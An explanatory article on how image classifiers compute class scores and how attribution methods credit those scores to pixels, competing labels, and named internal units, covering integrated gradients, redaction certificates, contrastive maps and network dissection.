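# Explaining why an image classifier says an object is present: attributions to labels, learned units and concepts

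## What an image classifier computes and what an attribution claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more output labels, the categories it can report, such as "horse" or "school bus". Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations. Programmers choose the operations and their order, and a training procedure sets the numbers used in them by repeatedly correcting the network's errors on many labelled pictures. The network produces one number for each output label, but these numbers do not show what in the picture produced them.

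An attribution method tries to explain a prediction by dividing it into shares and assigning each share to an item, such as a pixel, a region of the picture or an internal component of the network. In a label-level attribution, the items are output labels or internal components with names such as "snow" or "wheel", so the explanation is in words. For example, it might attribute most of the evidence for "horse" to "mane" and some of the rest to "grass". How useful such an explanation is depends on what the network computes.

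### From pixels to a class score

A digital picture is a table of numbers. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 16* (2025), a class on computer vision, describes a greyscale image as a two-dimensional array of pixel values. It describes a colour image as a three-dimensional array, with one layer of values (a "channel") each for red, green and blue.

A convolutional neural network, a very common design for images, passes this array through a series of layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across the picture, multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and writes each sum into a new grid. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on explainability, explains that this grid is called a feature map because high values typically mark where the filter's learned feature is present.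 The network usually sets negative sums to zero, and it often shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), filters in early layers look much like edge detectors, while those in later layers look more like objects.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given picture. A unit is one component whose activation a researcher can read off, usually a single neuron or one filter with its feature map (also called a channel). Training compares the network's output with the label on each picture and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what each unit should detect, so a unit comes to respond to whatever pattern helped reduce the error. People or software may give it a name afterwards.

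In the last layer the arithmetic becomes simple enough to write down. Many networks first average each feature map into a single number, so that the last layer receives one activation per unit. The class score (or logit) for output label *c* is then

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k + b_c$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of unit *k*, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that connects this unit to the label, and $b_c$ is the bias, a constant that does not depend on the picture. If activations are never negative, a positive weight makes the unit evidence for the label and a negative weight makes it evidence against. The sums are long. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network in which 4,096 units fed 1,000 output labels, which comes to about four million weights in the last layer alone.

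### Labels that compete and labels that do not

A class score can be any number, positive or negative. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* uses a toy classifier that gives a picture 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Chicken wins, but these are not probabilities. There are two common ways to convert them:

$$\text{softmax: } p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid: } p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_c}}$$

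| Output label | Class score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| chicken | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The softmax column adds up to 1, even for a photograph of an empty car park, because the formula divides each label's term by the total for all three labels. A label's probability can therefore change when only another label's score does. If the cat score falls from 1.0 to −1.0, the probability of chicken rises from 0.69 to 0.84, although the evidence for chicken has not changed. Subtracting 10 from all three scores, on the other hand, leaves every probability the same. When Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial pictures to show what a network had learned about a class, they maximised the class score rather than the softmax probability, because the probability can be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. They report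 that maximising the probability gave poorer pictures.

Softmax makes labels compete for probability, which suits problems where exactly one label is right. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) defines the softmax output as a distribution over mutually exclusive classes. Softmax is a poor fit when a picture contains two objects. *Multiple Instance Learning Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2016) gives the example of a picture with both a ping-pong ball and a person, where the top probability moves towards 0.5 instead of 1.

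The scores in the sigmoid column have no fixed total. Each label gets its own yes-or-no decision, so all or none of the scores can be high. *EUFCC-340K* (2024), which covers tagging images from museums, libraries and archives, treats each sigmoid output as a separate present-or-absent classifier for one tag. The multi-label scheme in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) also applies an independent sigmoid to each label's score.

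### Why a high score is not strictly a report of presence

Whether a high "horse" score means that a horse is present depends on what the training labels meant. The labels in ImageNet, the best-known dataset, don't quite record presence. Its usual version has 1,000 labels and gives each picture exactly one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a given class, then asked annotators whether that class was in each picture. A photograph that turned up in a search for "pier" and did show a pier was labelled "pier", whatever else was in it.

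In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues re-annotated the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, which is used for testing. They found that 33.3% of the pictures contain objects from more than one listed class, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the pictures show nothing from the list. Earlier estimates of the share of pictures with more than one class ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to first asking annotators for every visible object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in 650 of 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators picked something other than the ImageNet label as the main object.

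A classifier trained on such labels partly learns which label the dataset's labelling procedure would have produced. Beyer and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time. Two strong classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time, so they had learned regularities in the labelling procedure as well as whatever they had learned about computers.

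Swapping softmax for sigmoid does not fix this by itself. If each picture has only one label, a sigmoid classifier is still trained to answer "no" for a monitor in plain view when the label names something else. When Beyer and colleagues made the swap, accuracy on the original labels rose only from 76.0% to 76.3% for a standard network on their shortest training run. The scores for other labels are still informative, because a model's second and third guesses named something in the picture much more often than expected by chance, though less often than its first guess. A class score is best read as evidence for a label, and it is usually reasonable to assume that the label tracks the object's presence.

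### Where is not what

The oldest attributions for image networks assign importance to pixels. Simonyan and colleagues started with the case where the class score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is much more complicated, but a linear function can approximate it near a given image. The weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. A saliency map shows the gradient's magnitude as an image, with the brightest spots at the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

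Gradients describe only how the output responds to tiny changes in the picture, so attributions based on them can be badly wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$. As *x* goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The curve is flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient there is zero and attributes none of the change to *x*, even though *x* caused all of it.

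Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the picture with a baseline that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. Fade gradually from the black image to the picture, record the gradient at each step, average, and multiply by how far each pixel travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the picture, *x′* is the baseline and *F* is the output under study. The shares add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps bring the total within 5% of this difference, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the sum.

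Attributions can add up to the correct total and still divide it differently among the inputs. Take the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole change to *x*₁, the smaller input, which limits the result. Another method, which averages over the different orders of switching the inputs on, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness also holds when the path from baseline to input is curved instead of straight. The original integrated gradients paper argued that its axioms single out the straight path. Counterexamples to its uniqueness claims have since been found, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients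 Attribution Method*, argue for the straight path from other sets of axioms.

Even a perfectly accurate pixel map shows only which parts of an image mattered. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The map doesn't show whether the leaf counted as a leaf, as a patch of green or as a background that makes white wings stand out. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues describe a network that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A standard heatmap did not help explain the mistake. Their method, which looks for recurring patterns in the activations, pointed to two, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in pictures of people with shovels. This explanation is far more useful, although the names are the researchers' interpretation of example image crops and could be wrong.

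Some evidence has no particular location in the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction by greying out regions of the picture and using the results to fit weights that show how much a few regions count for or against the prediction. They admit that this method cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the tone covers the whole picture.

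### A horse detector with three units

An invented detector, small enough to check by hand, shows what changes once the items have names. It has one output label, "horse", a sigmoid output and three units in its last layer. For a certain photograph the numbers are these:

| Unit label | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| mane | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| legs | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| grass | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
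| (bias) | | | −1.5 |
| **class score** | | | **1.5** |

The sigmoid turns the score of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82. Setting the grass activation to zero lowers the score to 0.9 and the probability to about 0.71. Integrated gradients would return the same contributions if applied to the units instead of the pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline. The contributions sum to 3.0, the difference between the score of 1.5 and the baseline score of −1.5.

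The separate contributions add up to the total change in the class score, but not to the total change in probability. Removing the mane, the legs and the grass one at a time lowers the probability by about 0.39, 0.11 and 0.11, which sum to 0.61, but removing all three at once lowers it by 0.64. This is one reason to attribute the class score instead of the probability. Contributions also depend on the baseline. If the grass unit is 0.4 in an average photograph, grass contributes nothing here when the comparison is with that average instead of with zero. Each figure is correct for its own baseline, so an attribution is incomplete unless it states which baseline it uses.

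"Mane 1.8, legs 0.6, grass 0.6" looks like an explanation, but it leaves four questions open, and they need separate answers.

The unit's label, "mane", could be wrong without affecting the arithmetic. If the unit responds to any long dark fringe, including curtain tassels, the explanation in words is false even though the figure of 1.8 is still correct.

A correct label also doesn't show that a unit has much effect on the score. A fourth unit, correctly labelled "sky", might have an activation of 0.95 and a weight of 0.02. It would be the most active of the four units but contribute only 0.019 to the score. Fel and colleagues warn more generally that the concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses. In the last layer, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight. A unit in an earlier layer affects the score through many paths, so no single weight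 gives its contribution. Researchers instead use ablation, in which they switch the unit off and observe how the output changes.

A cue can be part of the object, as a mane is part of a horse, or it can be a context cue, which is evidence outside the object that tends to accompany it. Grass is a context cue for horses. If most horses in the training pictures stood in fields, grass is sound statistical evidence in similar pictures, but it misleads the detector when there is grass and no horse. An empty meadow that drives the grass unit to 1.0 gets a score of 0 from this detector, and so a probability of 0.5 that a horse is present. An attribution to grass can still be entirely accurate about the detector, because the fault is in the detector's reliance on grass.

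Finally, an attribution may leave part of the score unexplained. In the toy example, three contributions and a bias make up the whole score, so nothing is left over. If the same three units were in a layer of 4,096, with the same bias and a class score of 4.0, the other 4,093 units would have to contribute a net 2.5, perhaps 6.0 for the class and 3.5 against it. Even a full account of the last layer would not explain why the mane unit had a value of 0.9, which depends on all the earlier layers. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to a model unless it is the complete description of that model. Some remainder is therefore normal, but its size matters, and readers cannot judge it from a list of three named units with no figure for the rest.

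## Whether two predicted labels rest on one object or two

The horse detector had a single output label. A classifier with 1,000 labels often gives high scores to several at once, and the scores do not show whether those labels refer to different things in the picture. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of a screwdriver for which a network gave a probability of 0.49 to "screwdriver" and 0.38 to "syringe", two guesses about the same tool. A photograph of a baseball player can produce similar probabilities for "baseball" and "ballplayer", but in that case both labels are right.

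Comparing the saliency maps for two labels does not reliably show whether the labels rest on one object or two. The maps were almost identical for the screwdriver, but Xie and colleagues also show a picture of a computer keyboard and a mouse where the two maps look very similar although the objects are separate. They considered sorting label pairs by how much their maps overlap, but found it difficult to set a threshold that suited all cases.

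### A test that blacks out parts of the picture

*Peter Parker or Spiderman?* (Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2024) replaces the comparison of maps with an experiment. If two labels rest on different objects, it should be possible to destroy the evidence for either label and keep the other label.

Their definitions start with redaction. For a picture $I$ and a set $S$ of its pixels, the *S*-redaction, $I_S$, is the same picture with every value in $S$ replaced by one fixed value, normally zero, which turns those pixels black. If $f_l(I)$, the softmax probability of label *l*, equals *p*, then $S$ is a δ-attribution for *l* when $f_l(I_S) \le \delta p$. With δ = 0.2, blacking out $S$ has to remove at least 80% of the label's probability.

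Now take two labels with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a δ of at most 0.5. The labels are δ-disjoint if there are two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$, with no pixel in common, such that

$$f_{l_1}(I_{S_1}) \le \delta p_1 \quad\text{and}\quad f_{l_2}(I_{S_1}) \ge (1-\delta)\,p_2$$

$$f_{l_2}(I_{S_2}) \le \delta p_2 \quad\text{and}\quad f_{l_1}(I_{S_2}) \ge (1-\delta)\,p_1$$

The labels are δ-overlapping if they are not δ-disjoint and some single set $S$ is a δ-attribution for both. The second condition is easy to meet, since blacking out the whole picture usually lowers both labels, so the definition depends mainly on the first.

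The sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ are certificates that two labels are δ-disjoint. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by blacking out the sets and reading the probabilities, without knowing how Mummani and colleagues found them. Ordinary saliency maps have no such check, and different methods often give different maps for the same prediction.

To find the sets, the algorithm first runs integrated gradients once for each label. A separate program, the Segment Anything Model, cuts the picture into segments, and the algorithm averages the pixel attributions within each segment to get a ranking per label. It then looks for a disjoint pair:

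1. Divide each segment's attribution by the highest segment attribution for the same label, so that the two labels are on a common scale.
2. Give each segment to the label for which this ratio is higher, using the neighbouring segments to break ties.
3. Black out the first label's segments, highest-ranked first, until its probability is at most $\delta p_1$ while the other label keeps at least $(1-\delta)p_2$. Do the same for the second label.

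If that fails, the algorithm looks for an overlap. Using the undivided rankings, it blacks out segments in the first label's order until both probabilities fall to a fraction δ of their original values, then repeats this in the second label's order. The segments common to both runs become the certificate if blacking out those alone still lowers both probabilities.

Both main worked examples use δ = 0.2 and VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The first required blacking out 19 segments, chosen for "baseball". The second required blacking out nine, chosen for "Rhodesian ridgeback", which is also the picture's ImageNet label.

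| Output label | Before | After | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | 0.513 | 0.098 | at most 0.103 |
| ballplayer | 0.484 | 0.797 | at least 0.387 |
| Rhodesian ridgeback | 0.6275 | 0.0008 | at most 0.1255 |
| Labrador retriever | 0.1596 | 0.0135 | at most 0.0319 |

A second redaction, aimed at "ballplayer", completed the proof that the first pair is disjoint. The labels for the two dog breeds overlapped. In a picture with a bee and a spider, another network's labels "garden spider" and "bee" were disjoint, while "garden spider" and "barn spider" overlapped. Each result is correct, though the bee result used a looser δ of 0.4.

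These are selected pictures, and Mummani and colleagues give no success rate over a whole dataset. They report that the method often does badly for labels with very small probabilities. In one example it declared "moving van" disjoint from another label although the picture contained no moving van, so a disjoint result does not mean that both objects are present. An overlap does not prove that one label is wrong, because, as Volkov and colleagues point out, a single object such as a woollen cardigan can fit two ImageNet labels.

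Blacked-out pixels are a further weakness because a picture with holes is unlike the training images, and a probability may fall for that reason rather than because evidence was removed. The holes aren't always black, because the algorithm sets values to zero after preprocessing. For VGG-16, preprocessing includes subtracting the dataset's average, so the network in effect receives patches of average colour. Mummani and colleagues claim that this works well in practice, but not that it is the canonical way to remove information.

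Overlap certificates are also much harder to check than disjoint ones. Confirming that $S$ lowers both labels takes one run of the model, but the checker must also rule out every way of splitting $S$ into a disjoint pair, and a set of 30 segments has more than a billion subsets. Mummani and colleagues use a shortcut, growing a set for each label by adding neighbouring segments whose removal lowers that label more than the other. It detected a false overlap certificate that they had constructed for "aircraft carrier" and "projectile". The shortcut takes about 900 seconds per pair on a laptop, compared with about 16 for the overlap search, and it can miss a split.

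### Softmax competition

When the baseball evidence disappeared, the probability of "ballplayer" rose from 0.484 to 0.797. Nothing had made the player easier to see. As with the cat and chicken scores, one label gained because another lost, and a short derivation shows how. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula for label *t* gives

$$\log p_t = s_t - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The gradient of the left side is $\nabla p_t / p_t$. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by probability. Multiplying through by $p_t$,

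$$\nabla p_t = p_t\Big(\nabla s_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla s_j\Big)$$

So a pixel affects a label's probability only to the extent that its effect on that label's score differs from its effect on the weighted average. Suppose a region affects only the baseball score. The formula for "ballplayer" then reduces to $-0.484 \times 0.513 \times \nabla s_{\text{baseball}}$. Removing the region raises the probability of "ballplayer" at a rate of about 0.25 for each point the baseball score loses, although the ballplayer score does not change.

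In the real example, the redaction also weakened the evidence for "ballplayer". The combined probability of the 998 labels other than "ballplayer" and "baseball" rose from about 0.003 to 0.105, so the ratio of the probability of "ballplayer" to that total fell from about 160 to 1 to about 8 to 1. "Ballplayer" still passed the test easily.

Competition between labels can also make one object look like two. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows a photograph of a seabird that a network labelled "northern fulmar" with probability 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" with probability 0.221. Blurring one part of the picture changed these probabilities to 0.002 and 0.835, and blurring another part changed them to 0.962 and 0.002. If the two parts share no pixels, and if blacking out works like blurring, the labels are δ-disjoint at δ = 0.2 even though the photograph shows only one bird.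 The definition therefore establishes that the labels rest on separate evidence, which may come from two objects or from two parts of the same one.

Attributing the class scores instead avoids the competition, but an attribution of any single score will credit a region that raises every score equally, even though that region has no effect on any probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the picture to all the scores can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the softmax output. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) does this to a working network, making every score depend strongly on one corner of the last feature maps. Heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball were then badly distorted when computed from the scores, but unchanged when computed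 from the probabilities.

Advice conflicts on whether to compute attributions from probabilities or from the scores before softmax. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, especially for integrated gradients. It makes an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, because gradients of the probability shrink towards zero when the network is very confident. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap by weighting each feature map by its average gradient and adding the maps up. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse, with methods in the Grad-CAM family doing better on probabilities and methods like integrated gradients doing better on scores.

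### Why this label and not that one

The gradient formula also suggests a more useful question than "why fulmar?". Taking label *t* out of the sum turns it into

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla s_t - \sum_{j \ne t} \alpha_j \nabla s_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

The bracket is the evidence for *t* minus a weighted average of the evidence for its rivals, with the most likely rivals weighted most. Wang and Wang call this the weighted contrast. They show that many gradient-based methods produce it, up to a constant factor, when applied to the probability instead of the score. Cai (2025) derives a similar result for Grad-CAM in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, written as a weighted sum of differences between the maps for different labels.

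Simpler contrasts lose information. Subtracting the plain average of all the other labels changes almost nothing when there are 200 of them. Subtracting only the highest-scoring other label makes the maps for the top two labels exact opposites and ignores the third. Only the weighted version showed that, for one bird, the head counted towards both the first and third labels, and more towards the third.

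The same subtraction works on named units. If "mane" has a weight of 2.0 for "horse" and 1.9 for "zebra", an activation of 0.9 contributes 1.8 to the horse score but only 0.09 to its lead over "zebra". (*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this with concepts extracted from the network.)

Wang and Wang tested the idea on bird photographs in which the second most probable label had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the pixels that a heatmap marked as favouring that label, then measured the label's share of the top two labels' combined probability. The share rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the contrastive version. They then kept only the pixels marked as counting against the label, which should have lowered its share. The share rose to 0.418 with ordinary Grad-CAM and fell to 0.137 with the contrastive version.

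Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated much of this work with their own code. Starting from 0.288, their figures for the same test were 0.461 and 0.759 for the favourable pixels and 0.402 and 0.199 for the unfavourable ones, so the main result held up. But their heatmaps looked different from the published ones, with much larger negative areas. A separate experiment, which changed pixels slightly to raise a label's probability, matched the published result only after they corrected an equation and learned from Wang and Wang that the true limit on the changes was three times the published one.

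They add two reservations about the result. First, all the tests measure the label's probability, so a method that explains the probability was always likely to beat one that explains the score. Second, the contrast hardly matters when one label dominates. In pictures where the second label's probability was below 0.1, keeping the favourable pixels left the top label with a share of 0.981 under the ordinary method and 0.979 under the contrastive one. The method also worked on vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, but Grad-CAM's heatmaps were mostly meaningless there, so they had to switch to a different kind.

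Xie and colleagues apply the contrast to the question of one object or two. They run the classifier over its training pictures, record the top labels for each, and cluster labels that often appear together. For a picture with the top labels "cello", "violin", "banjo" and two kinds of guitar, this gives a cello-and-violin cluster and a guitar-and-banjo cluster. One set of heatmaps contrasts the clusters to locate the two instruments. A second set contrasts labels within a cluster. In that set, the bottom of the instrument's body favoured "cello" over "violin", and the middle of the strings favoured "violin".

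In one study, 120 students matched two heatmaps to two easily confused labels, a task where guessing would be right half the time. With separate maps for each label, students with machine-learning experience were right 45% of the time and beginners 40%. With the two-stage maps, they were right 83% and 75% of the time. The two-stage maps are more informative, but their clusters don't reliably show how many objects there are. The clusters are fixed in advance for each classifier, so a picture of a real cello next to a real violin would still get one cluster for both. "Mouse" and "computer keyboard" share a cluster because the two objects are often on the same desk.

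### Classifiers trained to give several labels

With sigmoid outputs, each label's probability depends only on its own score, so the gradient is $\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\nabla s_t$. Medical classifiers often use sigmoid outputs because a patient can have several conditions at once. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) uses a separate sigmoid for each abnormality and, during training, supervises each abnormality's explanation using only the regions annotated for that abnormality.

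Labels can still be hard to separate because their scores depend on the same units. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows this in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's heatmap for "motorcycle" also covers a person, while its heatmap for "person" barely highlights that person.

A different problem arises when developers count every missing training label as a "no". *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares the heatmaps of a network trained on complete labels with those of a network trained on partial labels. The two networks ranked the regions of a picture similarly. But for objects that were present, the highest attributions were much lower in the network trained on partial labels, while the lowest hardly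 differed.

The shrinkage follows from the training loss. For a label with score *s*, the gradient of the usual loss is $\sigma(s) - 1$ if the label is marked "yes" and $\sigma(s)$ if it is marked "no", where σ is the sigmoid. The difference is exactly 1 whatever the score, so each wrongly assumed "no" pushes the score down by the same extra amount, and these pushes accumulate over training. In the networks that Kim and colleagues used, the class score is the average of the heatmap's values, so a lower score means a fainter map.

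A faint map for "monitor" next to a bright one for "desktop computer" may reflect missing labels in the training data rather than weak evidence in the picture. Kim and colleagues partly corrected for this by multiplying all positive map values by five. With only one "yes" label kept per training picture in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, this raised average precision from 64.6 to 66.3 without retraining. Applying the multiplication during training as well, and discarding labels that looked like false negatives, raised it to 72.8, compared with 76.8 for complete labels.

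Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, go further and build a classifier for chest X-rays that has to produce a separate evidence map for each label before it can decide. For a finding *c*, such as an enlarged heart, a generator network computes a map $M_c(x)$ of changes to the X-ray *x*. Training pushes the altered picture $x + M_c(x)$ to be indistinguishable from real X-rays without the finding, and penalises unnecessary changes. A healthy picture needs almost no change and a diseased one needs a lot, so the map itself is the evidence. The classifier shrinks the map to a coarse grid and takes a weighted sum:

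$$p_c = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w^{(c)}_{ij}\, \bar{M}_c(x)_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\bar{M}_c$ is the shrunken map and the *w* are learned weights. The weighted map sums exactly to the class score, but this doesn't explain why the generator, itself a deep network, produced that map.

To measure how well the maps separate sick from healthy patients, Sun and colleagues put four maps in a grid, one from a patient with the finding and three from patients without it, and computed the share of the total attribution that fell on the first. Maps that did not differ between the patients would score 0.25. On the ChestX-ray8 dataset, Attri-Net scored 0.951 and the best existing method 0.688, and Attri-Net classified images about as accurately as a standard network. It was weaker at locating disease, with only 0.158 of the attribution falling inside the boxes that experts had drawn around it, compared with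 0.278 for SHAP, a widely used general-purpose method. Training with rough masks of where each disease usually occurs raised Attri-Net's figure to 0.327 but slightly reduced its accuracy.

Two labels may rest on the same evidence even when each has its own map. Sun and colleagues added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, and the text appeared in the average map for that finding. It also appeared faintly in the map for edema, a build-up of fluid, although they had not linked the text to edema. They suggest that the two conditions are correlated.

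## How learned units are given labels

The horse detector had units called "mane", "legs" and "grass", but its arithmetic did not depend on those names. In a real network, a unit has only a position, such as number 150 in a certain layer, so somebody has to find out what it responds to before an attribution can use words. A person can name a unit by looking at the pictures that activate it most, but one layer may have thousands of units. Automated methods record how strongly each unit responds to a large set of pictures, then search for words that fit the pattern of responses.

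### Network dissection

The best-known method, network dissection, compares the area where a unit is active with the area that an object covers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017). Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, use a later version with these steps:

1. Run many pictures through the network and record the unit's feature map for each one. The map is coarser than the picture, so enlarge it to the same size.
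2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all the pictures. The positions above this level are the active region.
3. Use a segmentation network, which assigns names to pixels, to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
4. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the active region with each concept.
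5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU.

If $A_u$ is the set of active positions for unit *u* and $C_c$ is the set of positions that show concept *c*, both taken over the whole set of pictures, then

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{|A_u \cap C_c|}{|A_u \cup C_c|}$$

Suppose the pictures have 10,000 positions in total, so the unit is active at 100 of them. Airplanes cover 150 positions, 40 of them active. The union is 100 + 150 − 40 = 210, and the IoU is 40/210, or about 0.19. Sky covers 2,000 positions, 55 of them active, which gives 55/2,045, or about 0.03. The unit gets the label "airplane" even though more of its active region is sky. Because the unit is always active at 1% of positions, a concept that covers 20% of them can never score above 0.05. The method therefore favours concepts that take up little space.

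The 2017 version set the level at 0.5%. Instead of a segmentation network, it used the Broden dataset, in which every pixel already had labels. Bau and colleagues had people check the labels for AlexNet, an older network they had trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 image patches per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people, counting only units that people could interpret consistently. In the first layer, where Broden had few words for the simple patterns that units detect, the figures were 37% and 82%.

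Network Dissection also tested whether single units are easier to name than mixtures of units. A layer's activations can be rotated, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. If the mixtures were as easy to name, the rotation would not change the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit. After a random rotation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, that number fell by 80%.

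### An airplane detector that nobody asked for

The 2020 study dissected a VGG-16 network trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, counting only matches with an IoU of at least 4%. Some concepts matched several units. The units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25).

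Unit 150 matched "airplane", although no training label was for airplanes. The labels did include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but pictures of those scenes do not always contain an airplane. The unit's IoU was only 9.0%, but if airplanes covered as much area as the active region, about a sixth of the active positions would be on airplanes. An unrelated unit would score about 0.5% under the same assumption. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues warn in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) that small IoU scores can be coincidences, and picking the best of 1,825 concepts makes a lucky match more likely.

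Bau and colleagues therefore tried the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane labels, "airliner" and "warplane". They counted a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation was above 23.4. Its balanced accuracy was 85.6%. This is the average of two rates, the share of airplane pictures it accepted and the share of other pictures it rejected, so guessing would give 50%. That is strong evidence that the unit has something to do with airplanes. (They also switched units off to see which ones the label "ski resort" depended on, but that tests contribution, not naming.)

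### Matching units to text

Network dissection can only use concepts that somebody has marked in pictures or trained a segmentation network to find. INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues, needs only labels for whole pictures. It chooses the concept for which the unit's activation best separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and it can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". It scores each concept by the AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more than a random picture without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a standard statistical test shows whether a result could be luck.

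The output units of a classifier make a good test of labeling methods because their correct names are known. For three ImageNet classifiers, Bykov and colleagues report that INVERT correctly named 73% to 87% of the output units and network dissection about 19%. The comparison put network dissection at a disadvantage because it had to use rough masks made from the boxes drawn around objects.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no labelled pictures. It uses CLIP, which turns a picture or text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that matching pictures and texts have similar embeddings. The inputs are the network, any collection of pictures and a list of words, by default 20,000 common English ones. CLIP scores every picture against every word. The method then averages the unit's feature map for each picture and picks the word whose CLIP scores across the pictures best fit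 these averages.

The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how "best fit" is measured. Oikarinen and Weng tested several rules on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as the word list. Cosine similarity, which compares the two sets of numbers over all the pictures, gave the right name for 15.9% of units. A rule that used only the 100 pictures with the highest activations, and marked down words that suited many units, gave the right name for 95.0%. Hidden units are harder to label because many have no one-word description. For 500 randomly chosen hidden units, the labels were a good match 65.5% of the time.

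CLIP-Dissect can label a unit with something that appears in none of the pictures. With a collection that contained no dogs, it identified the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog units. However, it ignores where in the picture the unit was active, and the quality of its labels is limited by how well CLIP handles the subject. Oikarinen and Weng mention astronomical images as a likely area of weakness.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) takes the pictures that activate a unit most, usually 30, and crops them to the parts that mattered to the unit's activation. It averages the CLIP embeddings of these crops into one embedding for the unit, then labels the unit with the text whose embedding is most similar. If no text matches better than an empty one, the unit stays unlabelled. Users can also search for units by text,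 for example by typing "watermark" to find units that respond to watermarks.

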